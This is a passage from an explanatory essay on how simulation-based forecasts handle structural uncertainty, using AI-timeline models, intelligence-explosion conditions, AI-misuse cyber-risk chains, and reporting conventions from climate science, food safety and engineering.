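The chosen law fits best even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and the exponential law fits so badly that it can be dropped. But the logistic and Gompertz curves give forecasts for 2100 that differ by a factor of six, and the chosen law's close fit is weak evidence for trusting it over either of them, because the twelve points used for the fit are themselves forecasts. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge that the fit shows the law can describe the assumed timing but is "not evidence of predictive accuracy".

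The Latin-hypercube sample included none of the rival laws. It varied the stocks in 2025 and 2050 but kept one timing curve between them, so in every run the stock completes 62% of its growth, on a logarithmic scale, by 2035. Since the sampled equation drops factory production, other laws would have affected its results only by changing how many robots exist when robots start building more robots. Those laws would matter much more to the claim that factories alone won't produce as many robots as there are people this century.

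Zaccone and colleagues list other limits. Parameters stay constant within each period, and robots retire at the same rate regardless of age. The model omits energy, materials and market saturation, and it uses a single number to represent all of production, from mining and chip production to assembly. They recommend measuring how long robots last and how much of their manufacture other robots perform. Data on service life would be especially useful, because service life had the strongest correlation with the required rate.

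### The AI 2027 simulation

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. One of the simulations behind it estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a leading company's best programmers, faster and in many copies.

The simulation used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, such as 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The forecasters extrapolated the horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder, and let progress speed up as AI began to help with research. They drew random values for inputs such as the required horizon and the horizon's current doubling time.

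The shape of the extrapolated curve affected the forecast as much as many of the inputs did. With every parameter at its median, the simulation gave September 2028 if the horizon kept doubling at a steady pace, and January 2027 if the doublings became faster.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long criticism of the simulation's structure, aimed largely at the accelerating curve. In that curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, n doublings take

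T (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

months, which never exceeds 10T. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its length at the start. titotal argued that the evidence for such a curve was thin, and that the 10% was a fixed number when it should have been uncertain.

With a curve like this, uncertainty about the other inputs also has less effect on the forecast date. Suppose the horizon is now one hour and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Reaching it takes 37 months with steady five-month doublings and 27 months with accelerating ones. If the required horizon is a hundred times longer, the steady curve takes 70 months and the accelerating curve only 39. A forecaster using the accelerating curve could therefore sample the required horizon over a huge range and still get a fairly narrow range of dates.

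In reply, the forecasters corrected parts of the simulation but defended an accelerating curve. They mainly argue that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would give it an infinite horizon, so the trend has to bend upwards at some point. That is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show when the acceleration will begin or how strong it will be.

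### The replacement model

In December 2025 the group released a new simulation, the AI Futures Model. It still relied on METR's time horizon, but it also represented the computing power that experiments need and the growing difficulty of finding further software improvements. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group broke the five years down roughly as follows:

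| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power of their own | 1 year |

The first row came partly from correcting an assumption the forecasters hadn't realised they were making. The old simulation implied that software improvements never become harder to find, so that doubling the research effort would double the rate of progress indefinitely. It also had a bug in how it estimated AI's help between the present and the milestone. Every run of the old simulation had both faults, so more draws or wider input ranges would not have exposed them.

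Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, later than the simulation's December 2028, because he expected unknown faults to make such models forecast too early a date. He made a similar adjustment to the new model. For an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of programmers, he moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. This is an allowance for what Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming call external discrepancy in their work on simulators, and like theirs it rests on judgement.

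The shape of the curve still mattered in the new model. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, changing the time horizon's growth from accelerating to steady moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034.

### Forecasts that move

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the structure of the forecast again. The three had found "huge weaknesses" in relying on the time horizon: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve.

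They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers. They preferred the uplift method. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, this method estimates how quickly u − 1 doubles and extrapolates until u reaches the level expected from an automated coder. The new methods changed the forecast dates only slightly. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although both new methods still extrapolate a recent trend.

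A much larger change followed on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. At that point a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the forecasters, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

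| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Lifland: median mid-2032, central 80% from mid-2027 to 2085 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters: likely in 2027 |

The November update doesn't establish that the December range was wrong. A superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, so if it arrived in 2027, the automated coder would arrive in 2027 or earlier. Lifland's December range began in mid-2027, so the new forecast lies near its early end, where he had put about a 10% chance.

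Probability theory gives a rough idea of how surprising such a change should be. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and updates consistently as evidence arrives, the chance that they will ever raise it to 50% or more is at most 10/50, or 20%. A single revision of this size is therefore unusual, but it isn't strong evidence of bad forecasting. Comparing the two forecasts also can't yet show which is more accurate, because the event hasn't happened. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the December range may look better than the November one.

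The five-year change in December 2025 is stronger evidence that a sampled range had left something out. The forecasters traced most of it to changes in the model, including one to an assumption they had not known was there, and said these had affected their views more than new data had. In November 2026, by contrast, the new information was largely about the world rather than the model.

Even the evidence about which version was closer to the truth depends on the measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%. Yet by METR's estimate, AI's acceleration of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. The two results are compatible, because AI can speed up research more than expected while most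 of the scenario's other measures lag.

### An intelligence explosion in 49% of draws

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress without any growth in computing power or the number of human researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worked out when this would happen in a model that divides AI research into tasks. AI has to improve fast enough in two ways: in the share of tasks it can perform, and in how much work it gets out of each unit of computing power. The conditions are

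gᵥ / g_R > 1 and k s g_h / [(1 − σ) g_R] > 1.

The first, about efficiency, compares gᵥ, the growth rate of the work AI does per unit of computing power, with g_R, the growth rate of research effort. The second, about capability, multiplies g_h, the growth rate of METR's time horizon, by s, the share of that growth that comes from better software, and by k, which converts longer horizons into a smaller share of work that only people can do. The parameter σ measures how easily research tasks can substitute for one another, and so how easily AI labour can make up for a shortage of human researchers.

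Tadepalli made 200,000 random draws of the six inputs. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. The 49% is the share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, and he states that it "is not the probability" of an intelligence explosion. Learning the rate of efficiency growth alone would remove 45% of the variance in whether a draw produces an explosion, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together.

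The parameter σ had a sensitivity index of only 0.02, although published estimates related to it differ widely. At σ = 0, research needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs cars and drivers. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a lack of the other. Whitfill and Wu, whose results Tadepalli uses, estimated how well computing power substitutes for research staff. Their estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research computing, but −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is compatible with zero, when they counted only experiments at the scale of the leading models.

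Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The two figures measure different aspects of what computing power does in research, so the disagreement is about model structure, even though it appears as two values of one parameter. Sampling from a single distribution between −0.10 and 2.58 would not resolve it, because a draw of 1.2, for example, would match neither way of measuring.

Tadepalli drew σ from the range 0 to 0.83, so no draw allowed easy substitution (σ of 1 or more). Including such values would change the result little. The capability condition would hold automatically, but the share of draws with an explosion could rise only from 49% to at most 56%, the share that meets the efficiency condition.

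The low estimate raises a harder problem, which the σ = 0 end of the range does not cover. The estimate concerns computing power for large experiments, but the model includes only the computing power needed to run AI researchers. With σ = 0 and the other inputs at their central values, the capability ratio is about 1.35 and the efficiency ratio 1.07, so the model still produces an explosion. If each advance requires large experiments, and a fixed supply of chips limits how many a company can run, a growing population of AI researchers would spend more and more of its time waiting for results. Tadepalli names this as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and notes that the model omits it.

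Efficiency growth, the most important input, involves a similar choice. Tadepalli combined four estimates, in logarithmic units per year: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The lowest counts only improvements that work at any scale, which excludes those that help mainly in very large models. He gave half the weight to the first estimate and a sixth to each of the others, and sampled around their weighted average of 0.92, mostly between 0.42 and 2.02. The lowest estimate is therefore far outside the sampled range. If it were the right measure, the efficiency condition would fail in almost every draw.

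Treating the four estimates as rivals and sampling from each separately, with the same weights, would slightly raise the share of draws in which the efficiency condition holds, from 56% to about 57%, because the first estimate is higher than the average. It would also show readers that a sixth of the weight rests on a measure that makes an explosion almost impossible, which they can't see from a smooth curve around 0.92.

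The model also rules out some routes to an explosion, because AI never automates all the research tasks and becoming better than the best people at a task counts only as higher efficiency. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, the speed at which AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, is central. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, research taste alone made successive doublings of research speed faster in 38% of the simulations. Averaging this figure with Tadepalli's 49% of runs would have no clear meaning, because the two models have different routes to acceleration and different definitions of it.

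### Cyberattacks as chains of steps

Estimates of the risk from AI often multiply the probabilities of a series of events. In 2022 the essayist Froolow published two essays on uncertainty in such estimates, one about parameters and one about structure. In the first, Froolow sampled people's estimates for each step towards an AI catastrophe and found that the typical result was much lower than the average.

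If a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the average probability of the whole chain is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The median is only 0.4%, because a few combinations with mostly high values pull up the average. Sampling the probabilities reveals this skew, but it can't reveal a second route to the same catastrophe that skips some of the steps, because every sample uses the same structure.

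*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) later applied much more detailed chains of this kind to cyberattacks. Its nine models range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. To get the expected yearly damage, each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

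To estimate what AI adds, the team asked how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight models, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. The team turned the answers into distributions and sampled from them. Each draw took all its values from one expert, which preserves a pessimistic expert's tendency to be pessimistic about every factor.

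In seven of the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, it lowered it. Murray and colleagues think this was partly a side effect of how the language model stated its uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, they used a distribution with the mean

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the damage estimate without AI runs from 1 to 100, with 10 most likely and a mean of 23.5. If the language model keeps 10 as the most likely value but gives a narrower range of 5 to 20, the mean drops to 10.8. Expected damage is then less than half what it was, although nobody has judged that a typical attack would do less harm.

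Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for the ransomware model for small firms, so their answers can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the model, and the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large. A range from either group alone would have missed much of this disagreement, and a range from both would still have left the model's chain of steps fixed.

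The way a model arranges the steps of an attack can affect a forecast as much as the probabilities assigned to them. An attack with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time has a 33% chance of success. If AI raises every step to 90%, the chance becomes 59%. If the steps stay at 80% but AI finds the attacker a second, independent route of the same difficulty, the chance becomes 55%. Murray and colleagues asked their experts about the steps and did not model alternative routes through a whole attack. They also treated each step as either a success or a failure, so an attacker who gets in but leaves traces has the same chance at the next step as one who gets in without leaving any.

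The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond with new defences, which would both tend to overstate the damage. They leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which would understate it. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They publish the numbers so that experts can find out exactly where they disagree.

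New kinds of attack are especially hard to forecast with this method because it starts from what attackers do without AI. If no amateurs currently sabotage uranium plants, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. The forecaster has to supply an absolute number without historical data. Murray and colleagues conclude that an attack nobody has imagined would require a different approach.

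## How should a forecast range be reported so readers know what it omits?

Forecasters can rarely calculate how much error comes from their simulator's structure, but they can tell readers what a range leaves out and how they have allowed for it. Climate scientists, food-safety regulators and engineers each have conventions for this.

### Giving a model range less confidence

The simplest convention is to keep the range but lower the probability attached to it. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, did this in its 2013 report. Under the highest of four emission scenarios, the central 90% of projections from 39 climate models put warming by 2081–2100 at 2.6 to 4.8°C above the 1986–2005 average. The IPCC published this as a "likely" range, which in its vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%. In a note under the table, it explains that the 5–95% model ranges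 "are then assessed to be likely ranges after accounting for additional uncertainties" or for "different levels of confidence in models".

The change raises the chance of warming outside the range from 10% to as much as 34%. If the uncertainty is roughly normal and "likely" means exactly 66%, a 90% range would run from about 1.8 to 5.6°C. About two thirds of the variance would then come from the IPCC's allowance for what the models miss, and the rest from the spread between the models.

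Lowering the confidence can allow for a range that is too narrow, but not for one that is in the wrong place. For 2016–2035, the IPCC drew on other evidence and moved its likely range below the models' own, to 0.3–0.7°C. Its next report, in 2021, acknowledged that this had made the near-term and long-term forecasts inconsistent. The IPCC still lowered the confidence by default, because nobody had found a reliable general method for weighting models. For global temperature, it also used other evidence, such as observed warming. Using more evidence can narrow a forecast, and several studies that did this had narrowed the model range substantially.

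A single confidence level also can't show which processes the models leave out. In its 2013 report, the IPCC gave a likely range of 0.52 to 0.98 metres for sea-level rise by 2100 under the highest-emissions scenario. It also named the one process that could push the rise substantially higher, a collapse of Antarctic ice that rests on the sea bed. The IPCC had medium confidence that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre during the century, but too little evidence to give probabilities for particular levels above the range. The sea-level chart in its 2021 report has a separate dashed line for unstable ice sheets and ice cliffs, reaching 1.7 metres in 2100, so readers can see the extreme case without mistaking it for the edge of the ordinary range.

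The 2021 report also lists what its main set of climate simulations omits. The simulations cover volcanic eruptions, changes in the sun and feedbacks from land ice only partly or not at all, and they leave out nuclear war, asteroid impacts, further pandemics and breakthroughs such as fusion power.

### Listing what nobody could quantify

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has stricter rules for such lists. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) ask EFSA's scientists to include as many uncertainties as possible in a probability, even a rough one. The scientists list the rest in writing, and the probability holds only under the assumptions they make about those items. If they state no assumption about an item, they are usually assuming that it has no effect.

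For each item, the scientists must state which part of the assessment it affects, its cause, how it affects the result, why they could not quantify it, what they assumed about it and what could reduce it. In the fish forecast, an entry for disease might read:

> The forecast assumes no disease outbreaks in twenty years. An outbreak would affect the growth equation and lower the stock. There are no records of past outbreaks in this lake, but records from similar lakes would help fill that gap.

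The entry does not call the risk small or unlikely. Benford and colleagues forbid words that imply size or likelihood, because scientists who feel able to use such words know something about the effect and should include it in the probability. By this rule, the sea-level range itself should include the IPCC's "several tenths of a metre", at least approximately.

The guidance also describes how to allow for a wrong model without listing every alternative. The scientists judge how far the true answer might differ from the model's, for example as a ratio, and multiply random draws from the two distributions. Suppose the fish forecaster suspects the logistic equation overestimates growth, and judges that the real stock at year 20 will be 0.7 times the simulator's output, with a 90% range of 0.35 to 1.4. Multiplying this ratio by the logistic outputs, whose central 90% runs from 180 to 613, gives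 a 90% range of roughly 90 to 590. Benford and colleagues warn that people making such judgements tend to stay too close to the first range they calculated.

### Separating model error from other errors

Engineers often have an experiment to compare with the simulation, which lets them estimate model error instead of only judging it. ASME's *Verification and Validation in Computations*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, presents standards that measure accuracy for specified quantities at specified test points. In the standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, V&V 20, the starting point is the difference between the simulated value S and the measured value D:

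E = S − D.

Model error is only one part of E. The rest comes from inexact inputs, from numerical error in solving the equations and from error in the measurement. If these are independent, their combined standard uncertainty is

u = √(u_input² + u_num² + u_D²),

and the estimated model error is E, give or take a multiple of u that depends on the confidence required.

Suppose a survey of the lake at year 10 finds 60 fish, with a standard uncertainty of 6. At the middle of the input ranges, the logistic simulator gives 69, so E is 9. The stated ranges of the growth rate r and the ceiling K contribute a standard uncertainty of about 19, and the numerical error is zero because the formula is exact. Combining these with the survey uncertainty makes u about 20, so the estimated model error is 9 ± 20 fish. This is compatible with no error, but also with an error of nearly half the measured stock.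 It would be true to say "The model agrees with the data within uncertainty", but mainly because the inputs are so uncertain. A report should therefore give E and u alongside that statement.

The report should also name the procedure used. *Comparison of the V&V10.1 and V&V20 Modeling Error Quantification Procedures* applied two ASME procedures to the same example and found that they characterised the modelling error differently. One procedure treated the input, numerical and measurement uncertainties as negligible.

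A test result applies to the conditions of the test, but a forecast usually concerns other conditions. Sandia National Laboratories, an American engineering research centre, calls uncertainties "traveling" if they carry over when the model is put to a new use. These include errors in the equations and lack of knowledge about the model's parameters. An error in counting the fish at year 10 affects only that survey, but a fault in the growth equation also affects the forecast for year 20, where the resulting error may be much larger.

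### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, separates variation due to chance from lack of knowledge. Its two cumulative curves give the lowest and highest probability that the outcome falls below each level.

Suppose the fish forecast covers many similar lakes. Growth rates vary by chance from lake to lake, evenly between 0.15 and 0.25 a year. All the lakes have the same ceiling, but the forecaster knows only that it lies between 500 and 1,500 and has no view about which values are more likely. To build the box, the forecaster:

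1. picks one value of K and holds it fixed;
2. samples r, runs the simulator and records the share of lakes below each stock level;
3. repeats this for other values of K and keeps the lowest and highest share at each level.

The stock always rises with K in this simulator, so the two ends of K's interval, 500 and 1,500, give the lowest and highest stock. The last column of the table also covers Gompertz growth, the alternative equation that starts at the same rate but slows sooner.

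| Stock at year 20 | Probability of a lower stock, logistic only | Logistic or Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7–24% | 7–100% |
| 300 | 31–65% | 31–100% |
| 400 | 50–100% | 50–100% |
| 500 | 66–100% | 66–100% |

If the forecaster had treated every ceiling as equally probable, the forecast would have given a single chance of about 12% that the stock falls below 200. Suppose a fisheries manager plans to restrict fishing if that chance exceeds 20%. At 12%, the manager would leave the lakes open, but the logistic box shows that the decision depends on a ceiling nobody has measured. Adding the Gompertz equation makes the box too wide to support either decision, so finding out how the stock grows matters more than refining the estimate of the ceiling.

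A p-box does not show which probabilities inside it are more plausible, even when the forecaster has a reasonable view. Its edges depend entirely on the ends of the judged intervals, which are often the hardest values to judge. It also covers only the equations used to build it, so a disease outbreak that they leave out could still produce results outside the box.

### What a report should contain

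A report on a sampled forecast needs to cover the model, its inputs, the runs and any tests. Here is how it might do so for the fish stock, assuming 10,000 runs:

| Item | Entry for the fish forecast |
|---|---|
| Model structure and main rivals | Logistic growth from exactly 10 fish, with constant r and K; the main rival is Gompertz growth |
| Input ranges and their sources | r from 0.15 to 0.25 a year, K from 500 to 1,500; uniform and independent; assumed, not measured |
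| Design and number of runs | Latin hypercube, 10,000 runs |
| Failed or discarded runs | None |
| Sampling error | About 2 fish at the 95th percentile |
| Meaning of the percentiles | Shares of runs, not judged probabilities for the lake |
| Tests against observations | None |
| Structural alternatives | Tried: Gompertz, central 90% from 92 to 206. Untried: disease, a changing ceiling, growth rates that vary from year to year |

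Failed runs are easy to leave out, and omitting them can badly distort a range because simulators often crash at extreme settings. If the ten runs that would have produced the highest outputs in a sample of 100 crashed, the reported 95th percentile would be about the 86th percentile of the full sample. The report should state how many runs failed and where in the parameter space they were. It should give the same information for runs discarded because they fit observations poorly, along with the rule for discarding them.

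The entry on percentiles helps prevent the most common misreading, as the label "design interval" did in the humanoid-robot forecast. In the entry on tests against observations, the most useful figure is how often earlier ranges contained the outcome.

Most people will see only the caption of a chart. This one is misleading, although both ends of the range are correct:

> Fish stock in year 20: 180 to 613 (90% confidence, based on 10,000 simulations).

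"90% confidence" turns a share of runs into a claim about the lake, and "10,000 simulations" sounds like evidence about fish. A sound caption is longer:

> In the central 90% of 10,000 runs of a logistic growth model, the lake has 180 to 613 fish in year 20. The runs vary only the growth rate and the population ceiling, over assumed ranges. A Gompertz model with the same inputs gives 92 to 206 fish. Neither model includes disease or a changing ceiling, and nobody has tested either against surveys of this lake.

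If there is room for only one caveat, the Gompertz range is probably the best one to keep, because it shows how much the choice of equation changes the forecast.

### Reporting simulations of AI

Simulations about AI have no settled reporting rules, but there are proposals. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, published in January, suggests judging an AI system by simulating how its decisions would turn out in many possible futures, and approving it only if the chance of an unacceptable outcome is low enough. Because the results depend on the simulator, Duffey would require every report to state:

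- the dynamics, interfaces and simplifications that the simulator assumes;
- what the developers calibrated it against, and how;
- how the results change when the key settings change.

Duffey's example shows why this is needed. A system makes 20 decisions in a row, and at each step there is a 2% chance that conditions turn bad and stay bad. A bold strategy and a cautious one had similar average scores over 200,000 simulated sequences each (8.75 and 8.87), but the bold strategy exceeded the limit for unacceptable losses in 7.8% of sequences and the cautious one in 2.0%. The 95% interval around the 7.8% was just 7.7–7.9%.

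That interval measures only sampling error. The bold system passes the limit whenever conditions turn bad by the fourth step, so the exact probability is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. If the chance of conditions turning bad were 4% per step instead of 2%, the probability would be 15%. The third disclosure would show this dependence, but not what would happen if bad conditions could end, because the simulator makes them permanent at every setting. Readers need the first disclosure for that.

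When calibration is weak, Duffey advises readers to treat the results as "bounds under stated assumptions" and not as real-world frequencies. The warning about frequencies is sound, but "bounds" is too strong a word, because a simulator with the wrong dynamics can produce forecasts that are too high or too low.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI, mainly its use in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. There is no consensus on good practice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and the field has no agreed standard for validating a model of catastrophes that have not happened. Workshop participants suggested partial substitutes, such as checking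 whether the ranking of important inputs is stable, or testing one step of a model in an experiment with volunteers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass internal checks and still misrepresent the world.

There was emerging agreement that the field should expect to use several models with different structures. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should increase when such models give similar results, and that differences between their results show which assumptions matter. They add that models with very different damage estimates may still rank safety measures in the same order, which can be enough for choosing between the measures. As with climate models, though, similar results are weaker evidence if the models share data or experts, or omit the same processes.

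The workshop also raised the question of whether a result is a low, central or high estimate, which few AI forecasts specify. A model that covers a handful of attack scenarios leaves out all the others, so its total may be closer to a lower bound on the risk. That may be good enough for deciding which defence to fund first, but not for certifying that a system is safe. Adding "lower bound" to the caption would be an easy improvement, provided the included scenarios are not themselves overestimated.

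Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every assumption with its evidence and confidence level, and revising the model whenever an assumption fails, not only on fixed dates. They also favour publishing general findings widely but sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies, since a detailed attack model could help attackers. Withholding those details conflicts with the checklist above, because outsiders can't judge a range without seeing its inputs. A report can at least name the withheld items and the body that checked them.

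### Do readers notice the caveats?

One objection to reporting a range with caveats is that readers will remember the numbers and forget the caveats. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give numbers, especially precise ones, too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. They still favour quantifying AI risks, partly because numbers make it easier to compare scenarios.

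Experiments support some of this worry. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers what probabilities phrases such as "very likely" meant in IPCC sentences. Their answers differed from the official definitions even when they had those definitions available. Many readers of the 2013 report may therefore have missed the downgrade from 90% to "likely". Budescu and colleagues recommend printing the numbers next to the words.

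Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory found in *At Home on the Range?* (2015) that people differ widely in how they picture the probabilities inside a numerical range. Some assume that all values are equally likely, while others imagine a peak in the middle. Adding a best estimate made more people imagine a peak, and simple graphics reduced these differences.

Forecasters may also fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments on more than 5,000 people. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The experiments did not test whether people remember a caveat about a model's equations, but they suggest putting the caveat into numbers or a picture where possible, as the Gompertz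 range and the IPCC's dashed sea-level line do.

Widening a forecast range to cover what the simulator omits hides where the width came from, though it leaves readers no separate caveat to forget. The IPCC partly avoided this problem by keeping the model range and changing only its label. Hawkins's *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5* goes further for the near-term forecast, plotting the assessed range alongside the unadjusted model ranges so that readers can see the adjustment. Eli Lifland did something similar for AI timelines by publishing both his simulation's dates and his own, which were later.

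The fish forecaster can do the same by reporting the logistic range of 180 to 613, the judged ratio of 0.35 to 1.4, and the combined range of 90 to 590. Readers can then update the forecast, which they couldn't do from the combined range alone. If surveys later confirm logistic growth, they can drop the ratio and use the logistic range. If someone instead measures the growth rate, the logistic range narrows but the ratio still applies.
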